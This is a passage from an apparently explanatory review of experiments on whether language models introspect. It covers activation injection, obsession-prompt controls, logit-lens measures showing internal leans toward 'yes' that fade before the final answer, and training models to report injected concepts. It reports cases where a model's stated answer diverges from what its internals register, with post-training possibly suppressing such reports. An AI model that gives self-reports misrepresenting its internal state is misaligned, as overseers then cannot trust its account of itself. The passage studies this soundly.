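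In one of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for instance, made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could remember the pairs, but hardly anyone mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

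In another study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging, after which they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of those people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. Qwen's "apple" resembles their answer in that both give a readily available explanation instead of the true one.

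The comparison fits the invented content better than it fits the detection. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have direct access to much of the content of their minds, such as their current sensations and what they are paying attention to, but not to the processes that produce it. Qwen appears to have nearly the opposite problem, since it can detect that something unusual has happened in its processing but can't identify which concept is active.

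The people in the review often failed to notice even that a change had occurred. In one study, high-school students discussed school busing with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the researchers. Most of those who had supported busing came out against it. The original supporters could report their new opinion, but on average they remembered having been against busing all along.

Nisbett and Wilson's observer control may be more useful for research on language models than the analogy. They proposed that a person's report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. In one experiment, people read a long job application, judged the applicant's intelligence, and said how much various facts had influenced them. Their reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. The guesses of observers who had never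 read the application correlated at 0.98, so the accuracy of the reports was no evidence of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues set a similar standard for machines in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

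In an injection experiment, an observer who sees only the prompt cannot tell injection trials from control trials, because the text is identical. A model that says "yes" on 30% of injection trials and on no control trials therefore does better than any reader could. But a model that injection merely biases towards "yes" could do equally well, and so could the translator when it says that it is thinking about bread. Neither would have recognised anything, so beating the observer shows only that the information came from inside the model.

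## Can a model tell an altered activation from an odd prompt?

A model may answer "yes" because of something inside it without detecting that anyone changed its activations. Lindsey's design can't show whether the model detected the change. It has only normal trials and injection trials, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that tracked only the second statement would score as well as one that tracked the first.

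Singh and colleagues add a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, to separate the two. They leave the activations unchanged and fill the prompt with statements that the model is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must bring it up in every response.

| Trial | "My activations were altered" | "Something is unusual" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | False | False |
| Injection | True | True |
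| Obsession prompt, no injection | False | True |

If a model reports an injected thought on the obsession trials too, its reports on injection trials may depend only on something being unusual.

### Two options and three

The experiment used 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich and vagueness. In the two-option version, the researchers told the model that half of the trials contained an injected thought. The model had to begin its answer with one number for "no injection" or another for "injection". In the three-option version, they said that a third of the trials contained an injection, another third had a prompt they had manipulated to make the model talk about a certain word, and the rest were controls. Because the model answers with a number, a bias towards the word "yes" can't produce a claim of detection.

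Singh and colleagues injected the vector at the last line of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and for most models stopped injecting it before the answer began. They wrote each version as a plain instruction and as a short conversation, and searched over layers and strengths for the setting where each model was most accurate.

| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reproduces Lindsey's pattern; also reports injections on obsession trials | Near chance, with too many "injection" answers |
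| Llama-3.1-8B | Few false positives, some detection | Guesses on both injection and obsession trials |
| Gemma-3-27B | Reproduces the pattern only in the conversational version | Mostly answers "control" |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection | Reports either manipulation on at most 7.7% of manipulated trials |

It is unclear whether the 8B Llama reproduced Lindsey's result. According to one appendix, the Llama models did so with both prompts, but according to another, the 8B model did not clearly reproduce the effect seen in the 70B model. Detection also varied widely between concepts.

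By the original standard, the 70B Llama would count as substantially more introspective than the Claude models Lindsey tested. Singh and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the standard. They conclude that the models' reports reflect general anomaly detection rather than specific sensitivity to injection.

The answers did depend somewhat on the source, however. With one wording, the 70B Llama answered "injection" on 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of obsession trials. This difference isn't evidence of introspection, because a model could rule out an injection just by reading the obsession prompt.

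### Missing the source of an oddity

On the three-option question, someone who could see the prompts but not the activations would recognise every obsession trial and have to guess between injection and control on the others. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, they would be right two-thirds of the time. The 70B Llama was right about a third of the time. Because it failed at a task that mostly requires reading, its low score is hard to interpret as a finding about introspection. The model may have had no information about its activations, or it may have had some and handled the three options badly.

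Success would also be ambiguous, because a model could detect that something is unusual, check the text for instructions about sushi, and answer "injection" when it finds none. It would get a perfect score without distinguishing an altered activation from any other oddity.

The answers on injection trials are more informative than the overall score. In the conversational version, the 70B Llama called these trials "prompt manipulation" about as often as "injection", although the prompt contained no manipulation. One would expect this if the injection produced a sense of oddity that the model attributed to either cause almost at random.

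A wrong answer about the source of an oddity doesn't show that the model failed to notice it. A passenger who sees the train alongside pull out may feel that their own train is moving. They have detected motion but are wrong about which train is moving. Similarly, a model could recognise that an active concept doesn't belong but wrongly attribute it to the prompt.

Singh and colleagues have moved towards this position. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the ability to tell injected from prompted states a "minimal requirement for second-order processing". In the later version, they treat source monitoring as separate from representing one's own states. They also concede, in an appendix to the earlier version, that there is probably always some prompt that could produce activations much like those under injection, in which case no model could tell the two apart in general.

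The settings that worked best made the task harder. For the 70B Llama, the best injection was at layer 2 of 80, and no model's best setting was above layer 8. The researchers also recorded each vector at the noun itself, in a prompt asking the model to say something about that noun. That early in the network, such a vector probably still mostly represents the word as text, so adding it to the last line of the prompt is a little like inserting the word "sushi" there. Injecting halfway through the network or later, where Lindsey got the clearest results, would be a fairer test of the distinction.

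On obsession trials, a model may also report an injection by inferring it from the text. Some of the statements say that the model can't stop thinking about sushi, and the detection prompt then says that a researcher may have put a thought in its mind. A model that treated both statements as true would report an injected thought about sushi without using an anomaly detector. So the same answer on two kinds of trial doesn't show that the same mechanism produced it.

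Not every odd prompt leads a model to report an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald's two models never did so when an unexplained "Blood." appeared in their own earlier turn. One stray word is much less odd than a list of instructions about an obsession, and the models were different. But if anything unusual were enough to prompt a report of injection, that control should have produced at least a few.

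### Seen or thought?

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Did I See It or Think It?* tests this ability in models that accept images by asking, in a single prompt, what the model sees, whether someone injected a thought, and what the thought is. Because the image and the thought have separate fields, the model can report a concept without having to attribute everything unusual to one source.

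Gemma-3-27B often put the injected concept in the wrong field. It reported the concept as a visible object on 22.7% of trials with a blank grey image. That rate fell to zero at half the injection strength and rose to 51% at double the strength.

The image could also interfere with recognizing the thought. When the image showed an unrelated object, the model usually named that object correctly, but its detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. With injection at a somewhat earlier layer, detection stayed at 45%, but the model named both the object and the thought correctly on only 9% of trials.

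Models also make the opposite mistake, reporting an injected thought when there is none, and these errors resemble those on the obsession trials. With the standard wording, Gemma did this on only three of 972 trials without an injection. With a paraphrase of the same prompt, it did so on 93% of the concept images. It reported an injected thought about "temptation" when shown an apple and about "loyalty" when shown a dog. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, made this mistake on 150 of 151 concept images even with the standard wording.

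Changing the wording can thus make a model that almost never mistakes ordinary input for an injection usually do so. This weakens any general conclusion from the obsession trials, including that a model cannot tell an injection from ordinary input. It equally weakens any general conclusion from a low false positive rate measured with only one prompt.

### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection, and the first is privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people need evidence.

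Song and colleagues based their standard for machines, the third-party comparison described earlier, on this idea. They were responding to Comşa and Shanahan (2025), whose *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. Song and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but nobody would call this introspection.

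The disputed experiment concerned a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Comşa and Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models but asked for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

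The comparison has to limit the observer's computation, because a model's activations depend only on its text and its fixed parameters. An observer with a copy of the model could recompute all of them. Singh and colleagues' formal definition runs into this problem. They write t for the text, h(t) for the activations and y for the answer that the model must give, where

y = g(h(t))

and g is some rule for reading the answer from the activations. They then require that t carry little information about y while h(t) carries a lot. Taken literally, no fixed model can meet this requirement, since t determines h(t) and h(t) determines y. The definition makes sense only for an observer who lacks the model's parameters or can't afford the computation.

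Injection avoids the difficulty because the text is the same on injection and control trials. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's experiment meets the condition by design.

A model can pass two other tests by reading the input, so they provide no evidence of introspection. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before the first layer, and these matched or beat the model. When Singh and colleagues rebuilt the labels so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. They found much the same in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict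 how strongly their activations favoured a known fact over a contradicting claim in the prompt. On the scores for the known fact, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time, and a classifier that saw only two names was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3-27B, the model was right 48% of the time and the classifier 57%.

### Second-order computation

The other condition is that the report comes from a second-order computation, in which the model represents something about one of its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Privileged access alone doesn't ensure this. A model that classifies a film review as negative derives that classification from its activations, as it does everything else, and nobody takes that as evidence that it introspects on its representation of negativity.

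The threshold rule mentioned earlier makes the objection concrete for injected thoughts. Write ‖h′‖ for the length of the activation after a possible injection, and let the rule print "my activations were altered" whenever

‖h′‖ > c

An injection as long as a typical activation, and at a right angle to it, makes the activation about 1.4 times as long. If ordinary activations are all roughly the same length, a model that reports an injection whenever the activation exceeds 1.2 times that length will catch every such injection and give no false alarms. Its report is accurate and depends on the injection without passing through any visible text. The report doesn't name the concept, so it isn't a translation of the concept into words. With an indirect question, this rule would count as recognition, although it only compares two numbers.

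In Opus 4.1, Lindsey's random vectors were harder to detect than concept vectors of the same size, which is evidence against this exact rule. But a rule that responds only to certain directions could still do nothing more than trigger a report, so the objection applies to any detector, however selective, until someone shows that it does more than that.

To show that, Singh and colleagues ask for evidence that the second-order process can vary independently of the first-order one. They draw on research showing that two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and that disturbing certain areas at the front of the brain can impair judgements of confidence without harming performance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) treats the critique as a measurement problem and notes that psychophysicists have spent four decades separating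 performance from judgements about performance.

In a language model, the counterpart would be an intervention that stops the model from reporting injected thoughts while the injected concept still affects its text. Singh and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues' study of the circuit as a first step. They argue that no behavioural test could be enough on its own, including theirs, and that even a perfect score on the three-option question would not establish second-order computation.

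Singh and colleagues propose separate machinery as evidence, but this can't by itself distinguish a monitor from a trigger. A threshold rule can be just as separable from the rest of the network, because deleting it would stop the reports and change nothing else. They partly allow for this in a footnote, where they call separability a practical sign of second-order representation and not part of its definition. They still need evidence that the model uses the supposed representation for more than one purpose, for example to answer differently worded questions, to discount the intruding concept and to judge which of its own sentences the concept affected.

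### Is "something is off" about the model?

In the original paper, Lindsey had already proposed an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism behind the "yes". Lindsey claims only a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness", and Singh and colleagues say they don't attribute the stronger notion to the researchers they criticise. They object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites. The remaining dispute is whether a state that registers "something is off" represents the model at all.

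On one view, the answer depends on what the detector normally does, since it can't have developed to catch injections. If it developed to register odd text, then its signal indicates odd text, and an injection sets it off by accident, as steam sets off a smoke alarm. The model's "yes" is then a mistaken judgement about its input that happens to be correct about its activations. If the detector instead developed to compare what the model is about to output with what the conversation supports, then its signal concerns the model's own processing, and it is reasonable to call it a simple kind of self-monitoring.

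The obsession trials can't distinguish these possibilities, because a list of instructions about sushi is odd text and also changes what the model is about to say. Researchers could learn more by asking the model two questions after the same injection: whether anything in the text is unusual, and whether anything in its thoughts is. A detector of odd text should make "yes" more likely on both questions, while a detector specific to the model's own processing should do so mainly on the second. Researchers would need to make the usual corrections for any difference in how likely "yes" is on each question without the injection.

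Definitions differ on whether the second kind of detector would count as introspection. *Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, requires the model to form and use a representation of itself as having some attitude to an internal state. The variable u in the toy example has no such structure. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) requires much less. It counts a model's ability to locate injections and compare their strengths as a real form of introspection, because the model computes something meaningful from a change in its own state.

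### Inference and transparency

Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their internal states, but they acknowledge that some philosophers explain human self-knowledge without one. Peter Carruthers argues that people work out their own states by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On this view, a model gains self-knowledge in the ordinary way when it detects an oddity, recalls that a researcher may be injecting thoughts and concludes that this has just happened. Its reports on obsession trials are then misreadings of ambiguous evidence, much like those people make about themselves.

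Singh and colleagues reply that the inferential view is easier to satisfy and is not what makes claims of emergent introspection interesting. This describes the debate fairly but narrows their conclusion. If Carruthers is right, people also largely lack a dedicated capacity for introspection, so its absence in a language model would not set the model apart from them.

Alex Byrne's account is a bigger problem for the indirect question. Byrne says people answer "Do I believe that it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Philosophers call this procedure "transparent" because people look through the question about themselves to a question about the world. A model that goes from an active concept of bread to "I am thinking about bread" does something rather similar. By Lindsey's argument, this is only translation, but a defender of transparency might accept it as a primitive form of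 self-knowledge, provided the model forms a belief about itself and doesn't just produce a sentence.

The transparent procedure doesn't work for the question about injected thoughts, because thinking about bread, however carefully, won't reveal whether someone planted the thought of it. A model has to use something else, such as how well the thought fits the conversation. The indirect question therefore still tests something the content question does not, even if translation turns out to be how people know much of what they think.

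## When a model says no but its internals lean towards yes

The experiments so far mostly raise the worry that a "yes" does not come from recognition. An experimenter can also wrongly conclude from a "no" that the model registered nothing. Suppose the recogniser in the toy example started with "yes" 20 logits below "no", because its developers had trained it to deny having thoughts. Its variable u would still add 5 to "yes" whenever a concept was out of place, but "yes" would remain 15 below "no", and the model would say "no" on practically every trial.

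*Latent Introspection* looks for a hidden lean of this kind in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The experimenters write the first exchange in advance. The user's message explains that a researcher can inject thoughts, and the model's reply is only a pair of brackets. While the model processes this exchange, they add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. They then remove the vector and send a second message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They begin the model's reply with "The answer is" and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

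### Injecting into earlier text

A transformer stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens, so the vector's effects on the first exchange are still available when the question arrives. But the vector isn't added to the activation that determines the answer. In Lindsey's main experiment, adding the bread vector to that activation raises the score for "bread" by α(w·v). Here, the concept can affect the answer only through attention to earlier tokens. The model also can't infer the injection from its own writing, because the brackets are the same on every trial.

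*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by vgel, a member of the team, had already shown how much the timing matters. With a cat vector left on, the same Qwen model answered that it was thinking about cats. When vgel injected the vector only into the first exchange, and began the model's reply with a claim about what the injected thought "seems to be", the probability of "cat" never rose above about 0.5% in the later layers. The words that became more likely were mostly ones like "inject", "concept" and "thought". Injecting early therefore removes most of the direct translation into the concept word, but not a general push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues found that push in Llama 3.1 8B even though they too had stopped injecting before the answer.

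### What an explanation in the prompt does

When the model wrote its own answer after an injection of the concept "cat", it answered no and wrote that there had been no injected thought. Yet the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. An experimenter who only counted answers would need nearly 600 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes".

Across nine concepts, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without injection and 0.3% with it. The team then added a document to the first message. The document explains how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. After this addition, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with injection but only to 0.8% without it, where a "yes" is a false positive.

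The document increased the effect of injection, rather than just making the model more likely to say "yes" overall. Injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. At the smaller multiplier, a model starting at 0.8% would have reached only 1.2%.

But the team injects the vector at every token of the first exchange, so a longer message also means a longer injection. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of length, vgel tried filler text of the same length and a version of the explanation that gave the wrong location for the injection. The last column below shows the cat results as changes in the logit difference.

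| Text before the question | "Yes", no injection | "Yes", cat injected | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.15% | 0.52% | +1.3 |
| With explanation | 0.76% | 53.1% | +5.0 |
| Explanation, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | +2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | +5.4 |

vgel concludes from the probabilities that length was not the only cause. The logits tell a different story for this concept. The injection pushed the answer at least as far after meaningless filler as after the explanation, and the filler prompt gave fewer "yes" answers because it started much closer to a firm "no". The average over all nine concepts is kinder to the explanation. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues give 0.8% and 4.8% for the filler, so from the same starting point as the explanation it produced a far smaller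 rise.

The explanation doesn't seem to help by telling the model how to look for an injection, because it helped about as much when the prompt wrongly said that the researcher had retrained the model's weights. A poetic text about salience raised the rate of "yes" answers to 47% on control trials, and injection lowered it to 30%, so a "yes" in that condition was evidence against an injection.

It also doesn't help every model. The team measures accuracy by averaging the probability of "yes" on injection trials and the probability of "no" on control trials, so guessing gives 50%.

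| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

In the Llama model, the explanation raised false positives to 97%. In the larger Qwen, adding any document to the prompt, even one about growing vegetables on a balcony, brought accuracy to between 79% and 94%. Singh and colleagues had found that this model almost never reports an injection. Their set-up differed in other ways, but a model that rarely reports injections under one prompt may detect them accurately under another that includes an unrelated document.

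### A lean that fades in the last layers

In the 32B model, the injection ends at layer 42, but the logit lens shows that the probability of "yes" doesn't begin to rise until about layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, it approaches 100% under the most favourable prompts. It then drops sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in two much larger models. They looked only at injection trials on which the model gave a coherent "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its value on control trials, and it fell again towards the final layers.

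The team considers three possible causes for the fading: post-training may discourage the model from claiming to notice an injection, the pre-training text may make such claims unlikely, or the question may be so unusual that the model falls back on "no". They tested none of these, so the fading doesn't establish that the model knows about the injection and is then made to deny it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives some support to the post-training explanation, since weakening a model's trained refusals made it report injections more often.

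In vgel's plots, "yes" rises in two steps, and the later step also appears, to a lesser extent, when nothing has been injected. The last layers may instead be partly correcting a general bias towards "yes". So the height of the peak means little by itself, and only the gap between injection and control trials at the same layer can count as a signal.

vgel and colleagues argue that even a shift too small to change the answer is meaningful. They picture the model as a collection of circuits, some of which always push "yes" down and some of which always push it up. A shift that appears only when there is an injection suggests to them that some circuit is responding accurately. That is a good reason to measure logits. It isn't yet a reason to speak of recognition, because the biased translator in the toy example also leans towards "yes" only when someone injects a vector.

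### Questions the model is unsure about

The team therefore asked four kinds of control question. With the standard description of injection, answers to 16 questions with a clear "no" and eight with a clear "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to six debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 points. Answers to four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points.

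The firm questions are weak controls, for the same reason that the baseline-corrected score was needed. The four confusing questions are fairer controls, and only their answers shifted. With the explanatory document, answers to the question about injected thoughts shifted further than answers to the confusing questions, by 39.1 points. Under several other prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted further. Injection evidently affects uncertain answers in general, but four questions are too few to estimate how much.

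Random vectors of the same size raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points over 16 combinations of wording and document, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. The effect depends on which direction the team injects, as it did in Opus 4.1.

Earlier, vgel had reported that the model could detect when a version of itself fine-tuned to write insecure code had processed the first exchange. In the later paper, this swap raised "yes" by 0.8 points on the questions about introspection and by 11.9 points on the debatable control questions, so the team no longer counts it as detection.

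### Which of nine concepts?

To test whether the model also carries information about which concept they injected, the team shows it a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asks it to choose. The model must answer with a number, and the team shuffles the list between runs. They read the scores for the digits at layer 62, before the signal fades.

They report the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can pick out one of eight concepts, and picking out one of nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Mutual information measures how much of this the model's choice supplies:

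I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. If the model's choices didn't depend on what the team injected, the two terms would be equal and I would be 0. If the model were always right, I would be 3.17 bits.

The model's choices carried 0.61 bits of information without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Someone who saw only the choice would be about as uncertain as if six equally likely concepts remained without the document, and a little over four with it. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which leaves about three concepts.

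The average combines very different results for the nine concepts. With the explanatory document, the model put 99.7% of its probability on "programming" when that was the injected concept, but it also favoured "programming" for many other injections. It almost never identified cats or bread. The nine concepts are not a random sample, since vgel and colleagues say they chose them partly for how well the model detected them.

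These figures don't measure detection. The team removes the "no injection" option before calculating them, so a model that gave "no injection" nearly all the probability could still score well on the remaining options. The paper notes that mutual information was highest where detection was at chance. Without the document, the model carried 0.61 bits of information about a concept while giving "yes" a probability of 0.3%, so a "no" doesn't mean that the concept left no usable trace.

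Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them. In the list task, for example, a trace of love in the stored activations could draw attention to the item "love", and the model could copy the number beside it. Because the model answers with a number, a mere tendency to say "love" can't explain the answer, but the answer would still be a translation of the content. The team accepts this limit.

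A control like Godet's could keep the injection and the list but ask which of the nine words the model likes best. If the injected concept's number again ranked highest, the list task would show only that the concept was still active. The lean towards "yes" is better evidence of recognition than the bits from the list task, because "yes" doesn't name a concept, but it still needs the controls for bias.

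### No successes on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. The researcher took this as tentative evidence that the ability comes from something in Anthropic's post-training, at the scale of its largest models.

The rule for success was as strict as Lindsey's, so a correct "yes" followed by the wrong concept counted as a failure. The text was coherent at low strengths but the concept didn't appear, and at high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of gibberish.

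Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model and scored the "yes" separately. The model claimed a detection in 31.7% of coherent answers with injection at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70. Correct naming ranged from 12.9% at layer 30 to 0.7% at layer 80. Most of the trials behind the null result used layer 84, and the rest used layers 70, 90 and 100. Layer 84 is about two-thirds of the way up, which was the best depth for Opus 4.1 but seems to be a poor one for Llama. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time.

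The researcher also used only two concepts, love and all caps, and ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save money. The result shows that Lindsey's procedure doesn't simply carry over to another large model. It is weak evidence about whether Llama registers injections, because nobody would have seen a lean towards "yes" without reading the logits. The detections at layer 30 don't prove that Llama registers them either, because it also often said "yes" about another model's thoughts.

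### Teaching a model to say "yes"

If a model denies what it could report, one remedy is to train it to report. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, did this with seven open models. Half of their training examples on detection contained an injected concept, which the models learned to report and name. In another quarter, the injected concept differed from the one the prompt suggested. The rest contained either a random vector or no injection, and on these the models learned to deny detecting anything.

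The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, named 71.2% of the concepts correctly, and gave no false positives on clean trials. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. Success on concepts outside the training set shows that the models had not just memorised a list of vectors.

The trained models had still learned a fairly narrow skill. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and rescaled them to equal size. When a vector pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), the model detected it 64% to 96% of the time. When the cosine was below 0.3, detection fell to 9% or less. The model also correctly rejected 94% of random vectors, but it had been trained to do so. Opus 4.1's weak response to random vectors was informative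 because nobody had trained the model to respond that way.

The indirect question is useful because nothing in ordinary training connects an injected vector with "yes", whereas training of this kind builds that connection. In Gemma 2 9B, Rivera and Africa found that the layers after the injection gradually turn different concept vectors towards one shared direction. When they projected the original anger vector onto the output scores, it had almost no effect on the scores for "Yes" or "No", but the transformed vector strongly promoted "Yes" and suppressed "No". A single linear rule predicted most of the transformation of the vectors, even for concepts not used to fit the rule.

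The trained "yes" is accurate, depends on the injection and doesn't pass through visible text. One could even say that the shared direction registers the injection. But the fourth premise, that the vector has no direct route to "yes", no longer holds, and we can't tell from the answer whether the model recognised anything before training. The controls also don't include an unrelated yes-or-no question under injection, which would show whether the new route is used only for questions about the model's state.

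A model that represents its own state should be able to use that representation for other purposes, such as discounting the injected concept. The trained models showed no sign of this. When Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, the five models they tested gave those wrong answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training. This is suggestive at most, because training had damaged some of the models (Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%) and some untrained models avoided the wrong answer only by producing garbled text.

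### What the 0.999 correlation supports

In the training examples of *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the reply already claims a detection, so the model learns only to supply the number of the injected sentence, not to say "yes". The gain carried over to concepts held out from training. The 1B Llama model reached 60.6% when the injection layer varied between examples, but only 28.2% when the layer was fixed. Training on random vectors raised its score only to 14.9%.

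The untrained model scored well below chance on the strength question, so it usually picked the weaker injection. Training may have raised the score to about chance mostly by removing that preference, rather than by transferring a skill.

The paper turned to location because shifts on the detection question and on factual questions had a correlation of 0.999. That correlation alone doesn't justify the decision, because it doesn't measure the relative size of the shifts. If injection moved the detection question by 1, 2 and 3 logits and the factual questions by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation would be perfect, but most of the effect would still be specific to detection.

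This is why the same correlation can be cited for opposite conclusions in the paper's main text and appendix. Both also report an average of −0.006 logits and a spread of 0.033, but the main text gives these figures for detection minus control and the appendix gives them for the control question alone. However, the appendix describes a different experiment, with "1+1=3" as the control question, different layers and strengths of up to 250. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce the same three figures, so the appendix probably assigns the main test's numbers to the wrong quantity.

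The main text attributes the "yes" answers to a general bias, which is therefore the better explanation for Llama 3.1 8B under that prompt, as the layer-by-layer shifts in *Detecting the Disturbance* already suggested. The main text also claims that the yes-or-no question is confounded in small models generally, but the evidence for this comes from one model. The prompt also had nothing like the document that made such a difference to Qwen 32B. Without that document, Qwen's answers hardly moved. Repeating the 8B test with an explanation in the prompt, and comparing the logit shifts again, would show whether the model has no specific signal or has one that this prompt did not bring out.

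## Tracing the circuit behind a yes answer

Most of the experiments so far use the model's answers to infer what happens between an injection and a "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey helped advise, looks for that step inside the network.

Macar and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma3-27B because other researchers had already published tools for breaking its layers into parts. They tested it on 500 concepts using Lindsey's prompt, and another model graded the answers. At their usual layer and strength, Gemma detected about 39% of injections and gave no false positives. It detected the trees vector on 97% of trials and the monuments vector on none. The researchers counted the 242 concepts with a detection rate of at least 32% as successes and the other 258 as failures.

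They measured naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim of detection, and called this "forced identification". Detection was highest when they injected in the middle layers, whereas forced identification kept improving as they injected closer to the top of the network. That fits the behavioural split between noticing and naming in other open models.

### Seven wordings

Before examining the network's internals, Macar and colleagues checked that the effect didn't depend on one prompt by trying seven wordings on Gemma and on the larger Qwen3-235B.

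| Wording | What it tells the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Half of the trials contain an injected thought | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | If you detect nothing, talk about any concept you like | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Only 20% of trials contain an injection, so be conservative | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Detection earns a reward, but naming any concept earns a penalty | Moderate detection, no false positives |
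| Structured | Answer in a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" format | Much less detection in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Injected thoughts feel like strong associations | Less detection, more false positives |
| Unprompted | Nothing about injection, only "Notice anything unusual?" | Less detection, more false positives |

The anti-reward wording directly tests Shiller's playwright objection, that the model says "yes" so that it can bring up bread. This wording penalizes bringing up bread, and the model still says "yes". An instruction may not remove an inclination, and a model disposed to talk about bread might start steering toward it before the penalty has any effect. But the alternative wording, which gives the inclination another outlet instead of forbidding it, supports the same conclusion.

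*Introspection or entropy?* asked its models, some of them from the Gemma family, for a bare YES or NO. Gemma has trouble with the structured format, so part of the paper's null result may come from how it asked.

The model's role also affected its answers. Gemma still detected injections, though less often, when it answered as the "user" or when the text had no roles. When the prompt described a researcher called Alice questioning an AI called Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, the model reported injections that hadn't happened, perhaps because they made the story more interesting.

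### Is there a direction that means "yes"?

A simple rival explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point partly along a direction that makes the model agree. Macar and colleagues looked for the best candidate by subtracting the average failure vector from the average success vector. With d for the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, every concept vector splits into two parts:

v = (v·d)d + r

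The number v·d measures how far the vector v extends along d, and r is the rest of v. The researchers then swapped one part at a time between success and failure concepts and measured the detection rate.

| Concepts | Unchanged | Part along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failures | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The part of the vector along d accounts for 27 of the 57 percentage points between the two groups, and the remainder accounts for 22, so the remainder matters almost as much as d. If d decided everything, exchanging the part along d would have brought the successes down to about 8.8%, and exchanging the remainder would have changed nothing.

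That leaves open a bias made of several "yes" directions whose effects add up. A test with opposite vectors deals with this possibility. Take two concepts, A and B, and inject first A − B and then B − A. However many directions contribute, a purely linear push towards "yes" can be written as a single vector p, and

p·(B − A) = −p·(A − B)

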